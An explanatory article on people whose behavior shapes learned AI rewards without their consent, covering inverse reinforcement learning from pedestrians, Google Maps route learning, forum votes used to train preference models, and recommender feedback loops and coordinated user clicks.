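# Bystanders whose behavior shapes a learned reward without their consent

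## How a machine learns a reward by watching people, and who counts as a bystander

Many AI systems work toward a reward, a numerical score for how well things are going. Engineers sometimes write the reward by hand, but often nobody knows how to, so they estimate it from records of what people do, such as which way they walk, which answers they vote for, and which links they click. Most of those people never agreed to tell a machine what to aim for, and many don't know that a machine is learning from them. A bystander is anyone whose behavior helps shape a reward, or who appears in the data for it, without having agreed to direct the system.

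### From behavior to a number

The reward for chess is easy to specify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A program that plays against itself and learns only from that score can outplay the best humans. A reward for cleaning a table is harder to specify, because somebody would have to decide how many points to take off for a streak, a broken glass or a pile of papers in the wrong place, and would certainly forget something.

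Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would explain observed behavior, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell introduced the IRL problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for the case where the observed behavior is optimal. In the usual approach today, as described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the engineer picks a form for the reward with adjustable weights, then looks for the weights that best explain what the observed people did.

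Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, learned a reward from pedestrians around a parking lot. They ran software on 92 surveillance videos of two outdoor scenes to label grass, pavement, sidewalk, cars and so on. The reward for standing at any spot was a weighted sum of 40 features, most of which measured how likely each kind of surface or object was at that spot and how close it was. The algorithm started with a guess at the weights, predicted which routes a person with those weights would take, and compared the features along those routes with the features along the real ones. It then adjusted the weights to shrink the difference, and repeated. Sidewalk ended up with a higher reward than open parking lot because many pedestrians in the training videos had kept to the sidewalk, even though cutting diagonally across the lot was shorter.

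In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) learned a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) from observed pedestrians and report that it carries over to entirely different environments. IRL appeals to engineers because the learned weights can be reused in new places, unlike a cruder copy of the moves people made at each spot. A walk past one camera can therefore affect how a robot behaves in a city the pedestrian has never visited. The method now works at a scale as large as Google Maps.

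A reward model is a program that computes a learned reward. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers usually build one for a chatbot by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it returns a single score for a prompt and a reply. Further training then pushes the chatbot toward replies with high scores. Lambert notes that this work and IRL address the same basic problem, though their methods differ so much that researchers often treat them as separate fields. Both turn recorded choices into a number that a machine tries to increase.

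### The noisy-choice formula and a lawn

People do not always pick the same option, even in the same situation. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, therefore describe a choice as a probability:

P(option) is proportional to exp(β × reward of that option)

Here exp is the exponential function, and dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options gives a probability. The number β (beta) measures how closely choices follow reward. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, regardless of its reward. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. In the limit, each observed choice rules out any reward under which another available option would have been better.

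Suppose a camera overlooks a lawn with a path around it. Of 100 passers-by, 75 walk around and 25 cut across. Dividing one probability by the other makes the sum cancel:

P(around) / P(across) = exp(β × (reward of around − reward of across)) = 75/25 = 3

Taking logarithms gives a reward gap of ln 3 divided by β. With β = 1 the gap is ln 3, about 1.1.

Rawat and Rust give the general version, for people who make a series of decisions: the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference between the values of the two actions, including later rewards. The calculation recovers only differences, so rewards of 1.1 and 0 fit the footage exactly as well as 101.1 and 100. The footage doesn't determine β either. If the engineer assumes β = 2, the gap halves to 0.55; with β = 0.5, it doubles to 2.2.

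If a delivery robot on the same ground maximizes only the learned reward, it always goes around, since 1.1 beats 0, even though a quarter of the walkers cut across. In practice the robot would also have an errand. Suppose its owner subtracts 0.05 for each second of delay. A 10-second detour then subtracts 0.5, which is less than 1.1, so the robot stays on the path. A 30-second detour subtracts 1.5, so the robot drives over the grass. The break-even point is 22 seconds. If the engineer had assumed β = 2, it would be 11 seconds with the same footage. These numbers are invented, but the robots of Ziebart and colleagues did plan paths that balanced time to the goal against disturbance to pedestrians.

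Jeon and colleagues treat every choice as evidence and update the estimate by Bayes' rule. With two candidate gaps, 1.1 and 0, a passer-by goes around with probability 0.75 if the true gap is 1.1 and 0.5 if it is 0. Each person who goes around multiplies the odds in favor of 1.1 by 1.5, and each person who cuts across halves them. After all 100 walkers, the odds have grown by a factor of about 480,000. Every walker contributed to that change, including those who never noticed the camera.

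Researchers differ on what the noise is. In the economists' models that Rawat and Rust survey, each person does what is best given circumstances that the observer cannot see, such as a train to catch. Jeon and colleagues call β a measure of how rational the person is, and derive the formula for somebody who settles for an option close enough to the best. The arithmetic is the same, but on the economists' reading the 25 people who crossed the grass had good reasons, while on the other reading some of them chose badly. An engineer who discards the minority as noise takes a side in this disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

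The gap of 1.1 also doesn't establish what the walkers cared about. They might have wanted to protect the grass, keep their shoes clean or avoid angering a gardener. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls IRL ill-posed because several different rewards can lead to the same best behavior. The ambiguity does no harm until conditions change. If the walkers were avoiding mud but the robot learned to avoid grass, it will still detour around the grass when the ground is dry, though the walkers would have crossed it.

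### Votes and clicks as comparisons

Much of the data about people's preferences comes in pairs, one item preferred to another. The standard tool for pairs is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert gives in this form:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of the two items. This is the noisy-choice formula with two options and β set to 1. If 75 of 100 readers prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is again about 1.1 higher.

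To train a reward model on such pairs, an engineer has it score both items and penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.29 when the preferred item scores 1.1 higher. Training lowers the average penalty over many pairs, and the model can then score items that nobody has compared.

The people who supply the pairs may be raters who know what their judgments are for, but they don't have to be. An engineer can use any record in which one option counts as the winner, such as a forum answer with forty votes over one with three, or a link a reader clicked over the link above it. Jeon and colleagues point out that a rater sees both options side by side, whereas with watched behavior the engineer has to guess what the person was choosing from, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference.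 For example, the reader may never have looked at the link above. Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, list it as a red flag when a system treats clicks or purchases as true preferences without modeling the circumstances in which people made them.

### Source, principal, affected party

A person can have three different connections to a system that learns a reward, and these are easily confused. A source of data is a person whose behavior the system uses to estimate the reward. A principal is a person whose wishes the system is meant to carry out. An affected party is a person the system's actions affect. Holding one role doesn't imply holding another, as the people around the lawn show.

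| Person | Source of data | Principal | Affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student whom the camera filmed, and who shares the path with the robot | yes | no | yes |
| Tourist who walked past once and flew home | yes | no | no |
| Operator who steered the robot around the lawn to show it the route | yes | yes | yes |
| University manager who sets the robot's errands but was never filmed | no | yes | yes |
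| Groundskeeper who repairs the grass, on leave that week | no | no | yes |

The student and the tourist are bystanders in this sense, but the groundskeeper is not, even though the robot's behavior may matter more to him than to anyone else in the table.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of the same kind of gap. A self-driving car could learn how to drive from the habits of its occupants, who would be both the people it learns from and the people it serves. Its driving would also affect everyone else's air and climate, but they would have no part in what it learns. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car was programmed, a large difference across a worldwide fleet.

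People can also be the source of a learned reward in more than one sense. Kitani and colleagues used their learned reward to forecast where a pedestrian would go next. A robot that uses such a forecast only to keep out of people's way treats their preferences as facts about its surroundings, like the slope of the ground. If the engineer installs the same weights, learned from the same footage, as the robot's own reward, the pedestrians' preferences become part of the robot's objective.

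### Four ways to become a bystander

Some bystanders are people whom a sensor recorded in public. For *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) mounted a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, at one of the busiest intersections on a university campus and recorded at busy times such as the break between classes. They tracked each person's position, speed and heading under a number that stayed the same from frame to frame. They kept the tracks of 20 pedestrians, combined them three at a time into 500 interactions, and estimated how much weight each pedestrian put on reaching a destination, keeping a distance from others and saving effort. The method needed no names or faces, and the paper doesn't mention anyone asking the pedestrians for consent.

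Others are people whose votes, clicks or writing somebody reuses for a new purpose. The Stanford materials describe an imagined conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers, where an AI assistant learns from past reviews how to help people write new ones. The reviewers wrote to judge papers, not to teach reviewing, but the assistant learns even from a curt report finished at midnight. Microsoft's chatbot Tay also learned from people, the Twitter users who talked to it, and Baum recounts how they soon taught it to be obscene. These users were writing to a chatbot, and some were plainly trying to steer it, so they look less like bystanders than like unappointed principals.

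Other people's devices also record bystanders, such as a visitor in view of a home robot or a stranger in front of a pair of smart glasses. The device's owner may have agreed to this, but the bystander has not. A visitor can even influence the learned reward without appearing on camera. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that finds shoes lined up at the entrance and infers that someone cares about tidiness, because someone must have arranged them. In a shared house, that person could be a guest who has already left.

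Finally, a system can infer things about people from their contacts. Suppose a restaurant app has the address books of five users who all like quiet places and all list Maria as a contact. The app can assign Maria the same taste, even though she has never opened it, and use that taste to rank restaurants for the group. She can't prevent this by refusing to sign up, because all the app's information about her came from people who did agree.

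### What a person might have agreed to

Consent can mean agreeing to be seen, to have one's data processed, or to direct a system. Someone who walks across a campus accepts that other people will see her, though they will mostly forget what they saw. The sensor at the campus intersection produced a numbered track that researchers could store, recombine and fit a model to, and it would be odd to say that she accepted this by going outdoors.

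Suppose, though, that all 100 people at the lawn had signed university forms to join a study of how pedestrians move. The university would then have had permission to process their data, but none of them would have agreed, by signing, that their route should decide where robots may drive. A woman who cut across because she was late might firmly believe that robots should stay off the grass, yet her walk would still be used as an instruction about where they may drive.

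Agreeing to direct a system also does not imply agreeing to be a source of data for it. For example, a resident may answer the university's consultation about robots at length but refuse to let any sensor follow her.

A bystander, as defined here, has not consented to direct the system. She may have consented to the processing of her data, but a signed privacy notice does not show that she agreed to teach the company's product.

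### Baum's three decisions

Baum argues that anyone who builds an AI system to follow a group's views has to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). All three decisions come up in the lawn example.

Who has standing at the lawn depends on where the camera points and when it runs, so people who avoid the lawn or come after dark have none. Baum argues that designers must settle standing at the start and cannot leave it to the machine, because any procedure for deciding who counts already needs participants. He compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere men first had to vote for. He also writes that Tay gave Twitter users standing by learning from them. If that is right, the 100 walkers gained standing when the camera was switched on, without anyone choosing to give it to them.

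The lawn example measures preferences by observation, so the estimate rests on revealed preference, meaning what people do rather than what they say they want. The two can differ in the same person, as in Baum's example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and designers could claim that either one finds her real view.

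The formula usually aggregates people's choices without anyone noticing. Seventy-five people who always go around and 25 who always cut across produce the same gap of 1.1 as 100 people who each go around three times in four. Only the first group disagrees about the grass, but a single shared reward makes the two groups look alike. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by fitting separate weights for each pedestrian and modeling how pedestrians respond to one another. On the campus data, their predicted positions were off by 0.26 meters on average, against 0.40 meters for a method with a single reward for everybody. Separate weights help with prediction, but a robot that has to decide whether to cross the lawn still needs one answer.

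If the camera counts crossings and not people, a student who passes ten times a day has far more influence than a weekly visitor. The Stanford materials make the same point about the imagined conference, where reviewers who write more reviews have more influence unless the designers correct for it.

With more than two options, combining people's views can lose all information about their preferences. Baum gives the classic example, Condorcet's paradox, in which three people rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to those votes are equal for all three options, so an engineer who looked only at the scores would conclude that nobody cared much which one the robot picked.

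For bystanders, the decision about standing comes first, and there are three main positions. One is to count bystanders' preferences along with everyone else's when setting the system's aims. Another is to leave bystanders out, so that only people who agreed to direct the system shape its reward. The third is to protect bystanders' interests, such as their safety and privacy, without treating their behavior as direction for the system.

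## Three systems whose rewards come from other people's behavior

On the lawn, one robot learned from 100 walkers. Google Maps, some chatbots and many video feeds learn from millions of people in much the same way. These systems differ a good deal in what those people agreed to and in who is affected by the result.

### Google Maps: a reward for every stretch of road

A route planner needs a measure of how much drivers dislike each stretch of road. Google's baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes how the company improved on this baseline by learning from the routes people drove.

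*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats each road segment as a place where a driver can be, and each permitted turn as a move to the next segment. The worldwide network has about 200 million segments, each with data on predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. The researchers trained on 110 million routes and kept another 10 million to check the results. All the routes came from people using navigation in the app, and Google had removed identifying details. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometers long and covered about 100 segments.

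Each move along the road earns a reward of zero or less, and a route's reward is the sum of these. The best route is the one whose total is closest to zero. Training starts from rewards close to the hand-tuned baseline, then compares predicted routes with real ones, as with the pedestrians around the parking lot. The program raises the reward of segments that drivers used more than predicted and lowers it for segments they used less.

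Suppose two routes lead to a supermarket. The main road has a total reward of −3 and a lane has −4. With β = 1, the noisy-choice formula predicts that 73 of 100 drivers will take the main road and 27 the lane. If 60 actually take the lane, training raises its reward and lowers the main road's until the prediction fits, for example at −3.3 for the lane and −3.7 for the main road. The planner recommends the route with the highest reward, so it then sends everyone who asks for directions down the lane, although 40 of the 100 drivers chose the main road.

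The researchers tried several kinds of reward model. The simpler ones score a road by its general features, so they can pick up a widespread dislike of unpaved roads. The largest also has a separate adjustable number for each link in the network, about 360 million in all, and each number can reflect only something about its own link. The driving results from nine test cities, including Cairo, Manila, Nottingham and Syracuse, show how much these numbers matter.

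| How the planner scores roads | Trips where its route exactly matches the one driven |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned from general road features, simple model | 45.5% |
| Learned from general road features, neural network | 46.3% |
| Learned with a separate number for each link | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate numbers together | 50.3% |

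Most of the improvement came from drivers' behavior on particular roads rather than from preferences that would apply on any road. Drivers who regularly use a shortcut therefore directly affect the reward learned for it.

The researchers also trained a separate model for each region on the trips made there, and each model did worse in other regions. A visitor to Cairo gets directions that reflect the habits of people who drive there.

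### What the receding horizon does

Predicting what a driver would do takes the most computation in training, because there are a huge number of routes between two points. Older methods handle this in different ways. Suppose a left turn leads to two routes home, a right turn leads to one, and all three have the same reward.

- Maximum-entropy IRL considers every route, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers will turn left. It is accurate but slow.
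- Bayesian IRL compares only the best route after each turn, so it predicts an even split.
- Maximum-margin planning assumes that drivers simply take the best route. It is fast, but it copes badly with the noise in real behavior.

Google's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, combines the careful approach near the driver with the cheap one further away. It first finds the best route to the destination from every segment, using a standard shortest-path method, and records the total reward of that route as the segment's value. It then updates the values H times with this formula:

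new value of a segment = ln Σ exp(reward of a move + old value of the segment it leads to)

The sum runs over all the moves a driver could make from the segment. After H updates, each value reflects every way of driving the next H segments, followed by the best route from there. The algorithm therefore models the driver as making noisy choices for H segments and then taking the best route for the rest of the trip. Setting H to 0, 1 or infinity gives maximum-margin planning, Bayesian IRL or maximum-entropy IRL, respectively, apart from small technical differences.

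The best setting was H = 10, which trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes compares it to the way people plan the next hour in detail and the next five years only roughly. It may well describe drivers better, but the evidence is weak, since the gain in accuracy over the next-best IRL method was 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The main benefit was that it made training on the whole world practical, though this still took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

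### How much better the routes became

Worldwide, the share of car trips that exactly matched the planner's route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. The researchers report a relative improvement of 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds. They had no worldwide data for these vehicles, but in the nine test cities the share rose from about 45% to about 56%.

These are large gains for a product that engineers had already tuned for years, but they measure only agreement with what people did. About half of all car trips still differed from the planner's route somewhere. A match is also weaker evidence of preference than it seems, because the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and a driver who follows the app produces a match whether or not she would have chosen that road herself. The researchers accept that, even after careful data cleaning,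 the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

Google calculates the rewards for all road segments in advance, on servers that have no access to individual trips, and stores them. An ordinary search program then finds the best route for each request. The search uses no individual trips, but the stored rewards still depend on all of them.

### The gate in Nottingham

A road in Nottingham, England, has a large gate, and Google's map data marked the road as private property. According to Barnes, the gate indicated to Google's systems that the road might sometimes close, so the planner sent drivers on a detour, which *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes as long and narrow. Drivers kept using the gated road without trouble because the gate is almost never closed. From their trips, the model learned a large positive reward for the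 gated segment, which outweighed the penalty for using it and made the planner favor that road for everyone.

The researchers treat the label as a data error that the model corrected. The label probably was wrong about whether a car can get through, and hundreds of uneventful trips would be good evidence of that. But a label of private property also concerns who may decide how the road is used, and the trips are poor evidence of that. Drivers can use a road for years whether the owner welcomes them or has given up objecting.

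The drivers supplied the data in this case. The owner of the road and the people who live along it were affected, since a recommendation from Google Maps can bring a lot of traffic. The people along the detour were also affected, presumably by having less traffic. Any of these people could influence the learned reward only by driving with navigation on, and their trips would count the same as a stranger's.

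The researchers found this case by looking for the largest learned numbers, and they found two others the same way. In Spokane, in the United States, the map showed a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative number that kept drivers away, which few people would object to. In Syracuse, the model began sending drivers down a road much like the one in Nottingham, except that this one does close occasionally. The detour runs along back roads and through parking lots, so the shortcut may still be the better choice on most days, but some drivers will arrive at a closed road because earlier drivers found it open.

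### What the drivers had agreed to

Drivers get more notice than anyone else in this section. Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone* explains that shortly after a user taps Start, the company begins collecting her location, her route and readings from the phone's sensors. The page lists improving navigation among the uses. Google says it deletes the data after processing and doesn't link map updates to her account. This is the current wording, which may differ from what drivers saw when Google collected the 110 million trips.

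Google Maps gives users little choice about sharing their location. A user who refuses loses turn-by-turn navigation, though she can still see a list of directions. BGR's *Google Maps forces you to share location data* describes the options as tapping Start or cancelling the trip.

So a driver has agreed that Google may process her trip for a purpose close to the one it was used for. It is harder to say that she agreed to direct the planner. Someone who taps Start on the way to a hospital appointment wants to get there, and would be surprised to learn that her trip helped decide how the planner treats a gate. Under the definition used here, most drivers are bystanders, even though they have consented to data processing.

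Researchers have since applied the same family of methods to other people. *Discovering Cyclists' Visual Preferences Through Shared Bike Trajectories and Street View Images* (2024) uses bike-share riders' routes to estimate which kinds of street they find visually appealing. Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey lists the Maps project among the large-scale applications of IRL, alongside work on taxi routes. It also describes a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that learns from people reading serialized stories and includes the text of each chapter in its data. A reader's decision to stop partway through a story could therefore help shape a learned reward about fiction.

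### Forum votes: from upvotes to comparisons

A company that wants a reward model for a chatbot can pay people to compare answers, but good comparisons are expensive. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that now makes the chatbot Claude, looked for a cheaper source. Their method, preference model pretraining, adds a step between ordinary language training and training on purpose-made comparisons. In this step, the model learns from judgments that people have already made in public.

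Their largest source was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. They gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. An answer with 40 upvotes scored 5 and one with 3 upvotes scored 2, so a pair of the two would label the first as better. The researchers drew two answers with different scores from each question, skipped questions where they couldn't, and got 5.8 million training pairs.

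The researchers chose how much weight the formula gives the questioner's opinion relative to readers' votes, and none of the voters had a say. Adding 1 to a base-2 logarithm has the same effect as doubling the number inside it, so the questioner's acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the answer's upvotes. For example, an accepted answer with 3 upvotes scores 3, while an answer with 4 upvotes that the questioner did not accept scores 2. This weighting may be sensible, since the questioner knows whether the advice worked.

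From Reddit, they took 1.1 million pairs of threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labeled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They used only forums that they believed had the best data, including ones on science, personal finance and relationship advice. Each comment appeared under its author's alias. They also took 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, each containing a page before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism, and labeled the later version as better.

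The researchers then simplified the data by replacing each comparison between answers A and B, where A was preferred, with two separate ones. They trained the model to score A higher when it was labeled good than when it was labeled bad, and B higher when it was labeled bad. Models trained this way did better on new tasks, by about 5 percentage points with 500 purpose-made pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model has to partly unlearn a detailed ranking from one forum to do well elsewhere, while a rough sense of good and bad carries over more easily.

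Forum training helped larger models in particular, even on tasks that had little to do with the forums, such as choosing between summaries, finishing everyday descriptions and judging whether actions were right or wrong. A person who voted on a technical answer may therefore have had a small effect on how a model judges a moral question.

### WorldPM: 15 million comparisons

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took the idea much further in *WorldPM*. Most of them worked on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. They asked whether a reward model keeps improving as it learns from more votes, as language models do with more text.

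To choose a forum, they first collected 800,000 pairs of answers each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, another question-and-answer site. In each pair, they treated the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the better one. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each set and tested the resulting models on several collections of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model got right, where guessing would get about 50.

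| Test | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics board only | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| Questions with checkable answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 |
| RMB: helpfulness and harmlessness, mostly judged by GPT-4 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| RewardBench: chat, reasoning and safety | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
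| RM-Bench: chat, code, mathematics and safety | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 |

Stack Exchange votes predicted every test better than Reddit or Quora votes did, so the researchers used Stack Exchange for the main experiment. From then on, people who voted on Reddit and Quora had no influence on the reward.

The mathematics column is stranger, because people who vote on mathematics answers are a small and unusual group, yet a model trained only on their votes did about as well as one trained on the whole network. The researchers conclude that general human preferences carry over from one subject to another. That may be part of the reason. Another may be that many of the test questions favor careful, correct answers, as mathematics voters do. Both models predicted the choices of ordinary chatbot users correctly only about 63% of the time.

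For the main experiment, they gathered about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The results depended on what they tested.

On adversarial tests, where one answer looks good but contains a planted error or misses the question, all the models improved steadily with more data. On objective tests, which have a correct answer, the results depended on model size. The smallest model didn't learn to generalize to any of them, the middle one improved on a few and got worse on some harder ones, and the largest improved on all of them.

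On subjective tests of which answer people prefer, more votes brought no steady improvement at any size. This held whether the judgments came from Chatbot Arena users, trained experts or GPT-4.

The researchers suspected that style was partly to blame, since some judges like long answers with many headings and lists. Early in training, the model got 82% of pairs right when the longer answer had won but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more data, it caught up on the second kind and relied less on length, so it disagreed with judges who do favor length. When the researchers corrected for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on two of the three sets, but more training data still didn't help, and they don't settle why.

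This matters for whether a system can learn what people want from bystanders' behavior. Fifteen million comparisons made the model better at recognizing mistakes, which most people would want it to recognize, but helped it much less in predicting preferences that differ from person to person. Net votes are poorly suited to predicting those preferences anyway, because an answer with 40 upvotes and no downvotes gets the same score as one with 90 upvotes and 50 downvotes, even though readers disagreed about the second.

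The votes were still useful as a starting point. The researchers took the forum-trained model, trained it further on purpose-made comparisons and measured the difference the forum stage made. With about 7,000 comparisons, the forum stage raised the largest model's accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% on a mathematics test and from 60.8% to 69.3% on a coding test. With 800,000 comparisons, the gains on the same tests fell to 3.7 and 1.3 points. When the researchers added the model to Alibaba's process for training chatbots, scores on in-house evaluations rose by 4% to 8%.

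### What the voters had agreed to

These rewards came from forum members who wrote answers and readers who voted on them. A reader votes to tell other readers that an answer is worth their time. Askell and colleagues used copies of the forums' data that were already available for download, so they didn't need to contact the voters. Any permission would have to come from the terms that members accepted when they joined. Those terms might allow a company to reuse a vote, but someone who voted on an answer about gardening still wasn't expressing a wish about how chatbots should behave.

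The result affects people who use a chatbot trained with the model, most of whom have probably never voted on Stack Exchange. The voters' strictness probably helps users who ask about mathematics, but someone who asks about grief gets an assistant that learned part of what a good answer looks like from people judging technical ones. Askell and colleagues note that the choice of who provides feedback has broad implications.

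### How one person's clicks change another person's feed

Recommenders are programs that choose the next video, song or product to show someone. They rely on implicit feedback, which is behavior such as clicks, viewing time and shares that engineers treat as signs of preference. Many use collaborative filtering, which uses other people's behavior to predict what one person will like.

A recommender's data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell records how much a user engaged with an item, and most cells are empty because each user has seen only a small share of the items. The recommender fills the empty cells by fitting a few underlying patterns to the filled ones. In the simplest case there is one pattern, so every row is a multiple of every other row. Suppose Ana watched 4 cooking videos and 2 chess videos, and Ben watched 2 cooking videos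 and has never seen a chess video. The recommender predicts that Ben would watch 1 chess video. If Ana watches 2 more chess videos, her row becomes 4 and 4, and the prediction for Ben rises to 2. Ben now sees more chess in his feed, although his own behavior hasn't changed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users, uses predictions like these to rank videos. For each user, the system predicts how long she would watch a video and whether she would like or share it. It multiplies these predictions by weights, adds them up, and shows her the videos with the highest totals. The predictions are based on users' behavior, but the company sets the weights according to its business goals.

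### A feedback loop

A recommender also affects the data it will learn from next, because people can only click on what they see. Suppose two songs are equally good, and listeners who see either one are equally likely to click on it. If the first song happens to start with 60% of the exposure and the second with 40%, the clicks also split 60 to 40. If the system then hands out exposure in proportion to clicks, the shares don't change, and the first song keeps the lead it got by chance.

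Many systems favor the leader more strongly than that. Suppose each song's exposure follows the square of its clicks. If the first song's share is s, its next share is:

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

The first song's share rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. After these three rounds, the click data seem to show that listeners prefer the first song to the second by 24 to 1, even though nobody in the example prefers it.

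The square is an invented rule, but real systems can be about as lopsided. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) trained a recommender model from the music service Deezer on a million playlists made by Spotify users. The model gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of the artists. Songs that were common in the playlists got more than their share of recommendations, and many rare songs got none. A listener who adds a hit to a playlist makes it slightly harder for other listeners to find other songs.

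### People who click for somebody else's sake

Some users know that their clicks affect other people and act on it. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) asked 100 users of recommendation platforms whether they had ever interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to change what others would see. Thirty-two said they had. The sample is too small to give a precise figure for all users, but the practice clearly extends beyond a handful of activists.

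Their main contribution is a mathematical model of what happens when such people act together. In the model, a majority of users like popular items and a minority like niche ones. The recommender can't learn every pattern in the table of users and items, so it keeps only the stronger ones. The minority's tastes form a weak pattern because few users share them.

In an invented example, ninety readers like a popular book and ten like a niche book, with each like recorded as 1. A pattern's strength is usually measured by its singular value, which here is the square root of the number of readers. The popular pattern has a strength of about 9.5 and the niche pattern about 3.2. If the recommender drops every pattern below 4, it loses all information about what the ten readers like and has no basis for recommending the niche book to them.

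Now suppose 20 of the majority agree to click on the niche book as well, with a strength of 0.9. The weaker pattern rises to about 4.6, so the recommender keeps it and shows the ten readers their book. The 20 helpers still see the popular book, because their interest in it is 1 and their apparent interest in the niche book is only 0.9. If they had clicked with a strength above 1, the recommender would have shown them the niche book instead.

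Fedorova and colleagues prove that a collective can improve recommendations for the minority without making anyone else's worse, if its clicks fall within the right range. They also show that the platform can gain better recommendations and, if it earns money from engagement, more engagement. In a test on data from the book site Goodreads, they simulated readers of bestsellers adding niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved considerably, with very little loss of accuracy overall. However, the simulated collective consisted of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, and a real campaign would struggle to recruit so many.

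Smaller groups may be able to influence recommendations with better tactics. In simulations by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, fans chose where in their playlists to insert a new song, for instance just before a very popular one. Groups controlling less than 0.01% of the playlists got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared in playlists equally often. Putting the song in the same position in every playlist hardly worked.

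People who do this are no longer bystanders in the ordinary sense, because they are trying to direct the system. But nobody appointed them, and the other users don't know about it. Most people would probably approve of doing this for a neglected author, but the same technique would work for a group that wanted to promote a worthless product. A click may also reflect what somebody wants for others, which widens the gap between clicks and stated wishes.

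### A field experiment on spillover between users

The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how hard it is to get direct evidence that one user's behavior changes another's feed. In spring 2022, the Chinese video app ran a bedtime campaign, for which it recorded short videos of 28 celebrities reminding viewers to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the videos' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users, each of whom got at most one boosted reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 for whom the scores weren't raised.

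The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost than in the group without it, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. In relative terms, the share of game videos in recommendations was also about 4% higher with the boost, and the share of book videos was about 2.4% lower.

The researchers think the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos for it to learn that they liked them. The reminders produced new clicks, and the system adjusted. Recommendations grew most in categories whose audience overlaps with that of celebrity videos, which supports this explanation. The researchers can't rule out that the reminders also made people like the app more in general, though viewing of live streams, which a different part of the app handles, didn't change.

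All these figures measure the effect of the boost on the group that received it. The experiment didn't measure whether that group's clicks also changed everyone else's feeds, but Luo and colleagues discuss two ways they could. The app trains parts of its recommender on everyone's behavior together, so clicks from the boosted group could change the predictions for others. Videos that became popular in that group could also get higher scores everywhere.

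They expect the effect to be small. Only a tenth of users were in the boosted group, the boost changed about 0.25% of the videos each of them saw in a day, and a user's feed depends mainly on her own history. If there was spillover, it made the two groups more alike, so the true effect of the campaign would be larger than the measured one. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody observed the spillover itself. To measure it, the company would have to train a separate recommender for each group, so that neither recommender learned from the other group's behavior.

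The modest spillover expected here is also weak evidence about recommenders in general, because the campaign made a tiny change for a tenth of the users over one week. In ordinary operation, all users supply data all the time, and collaborative filtering works only because each person's behavior affects the predictions for others.

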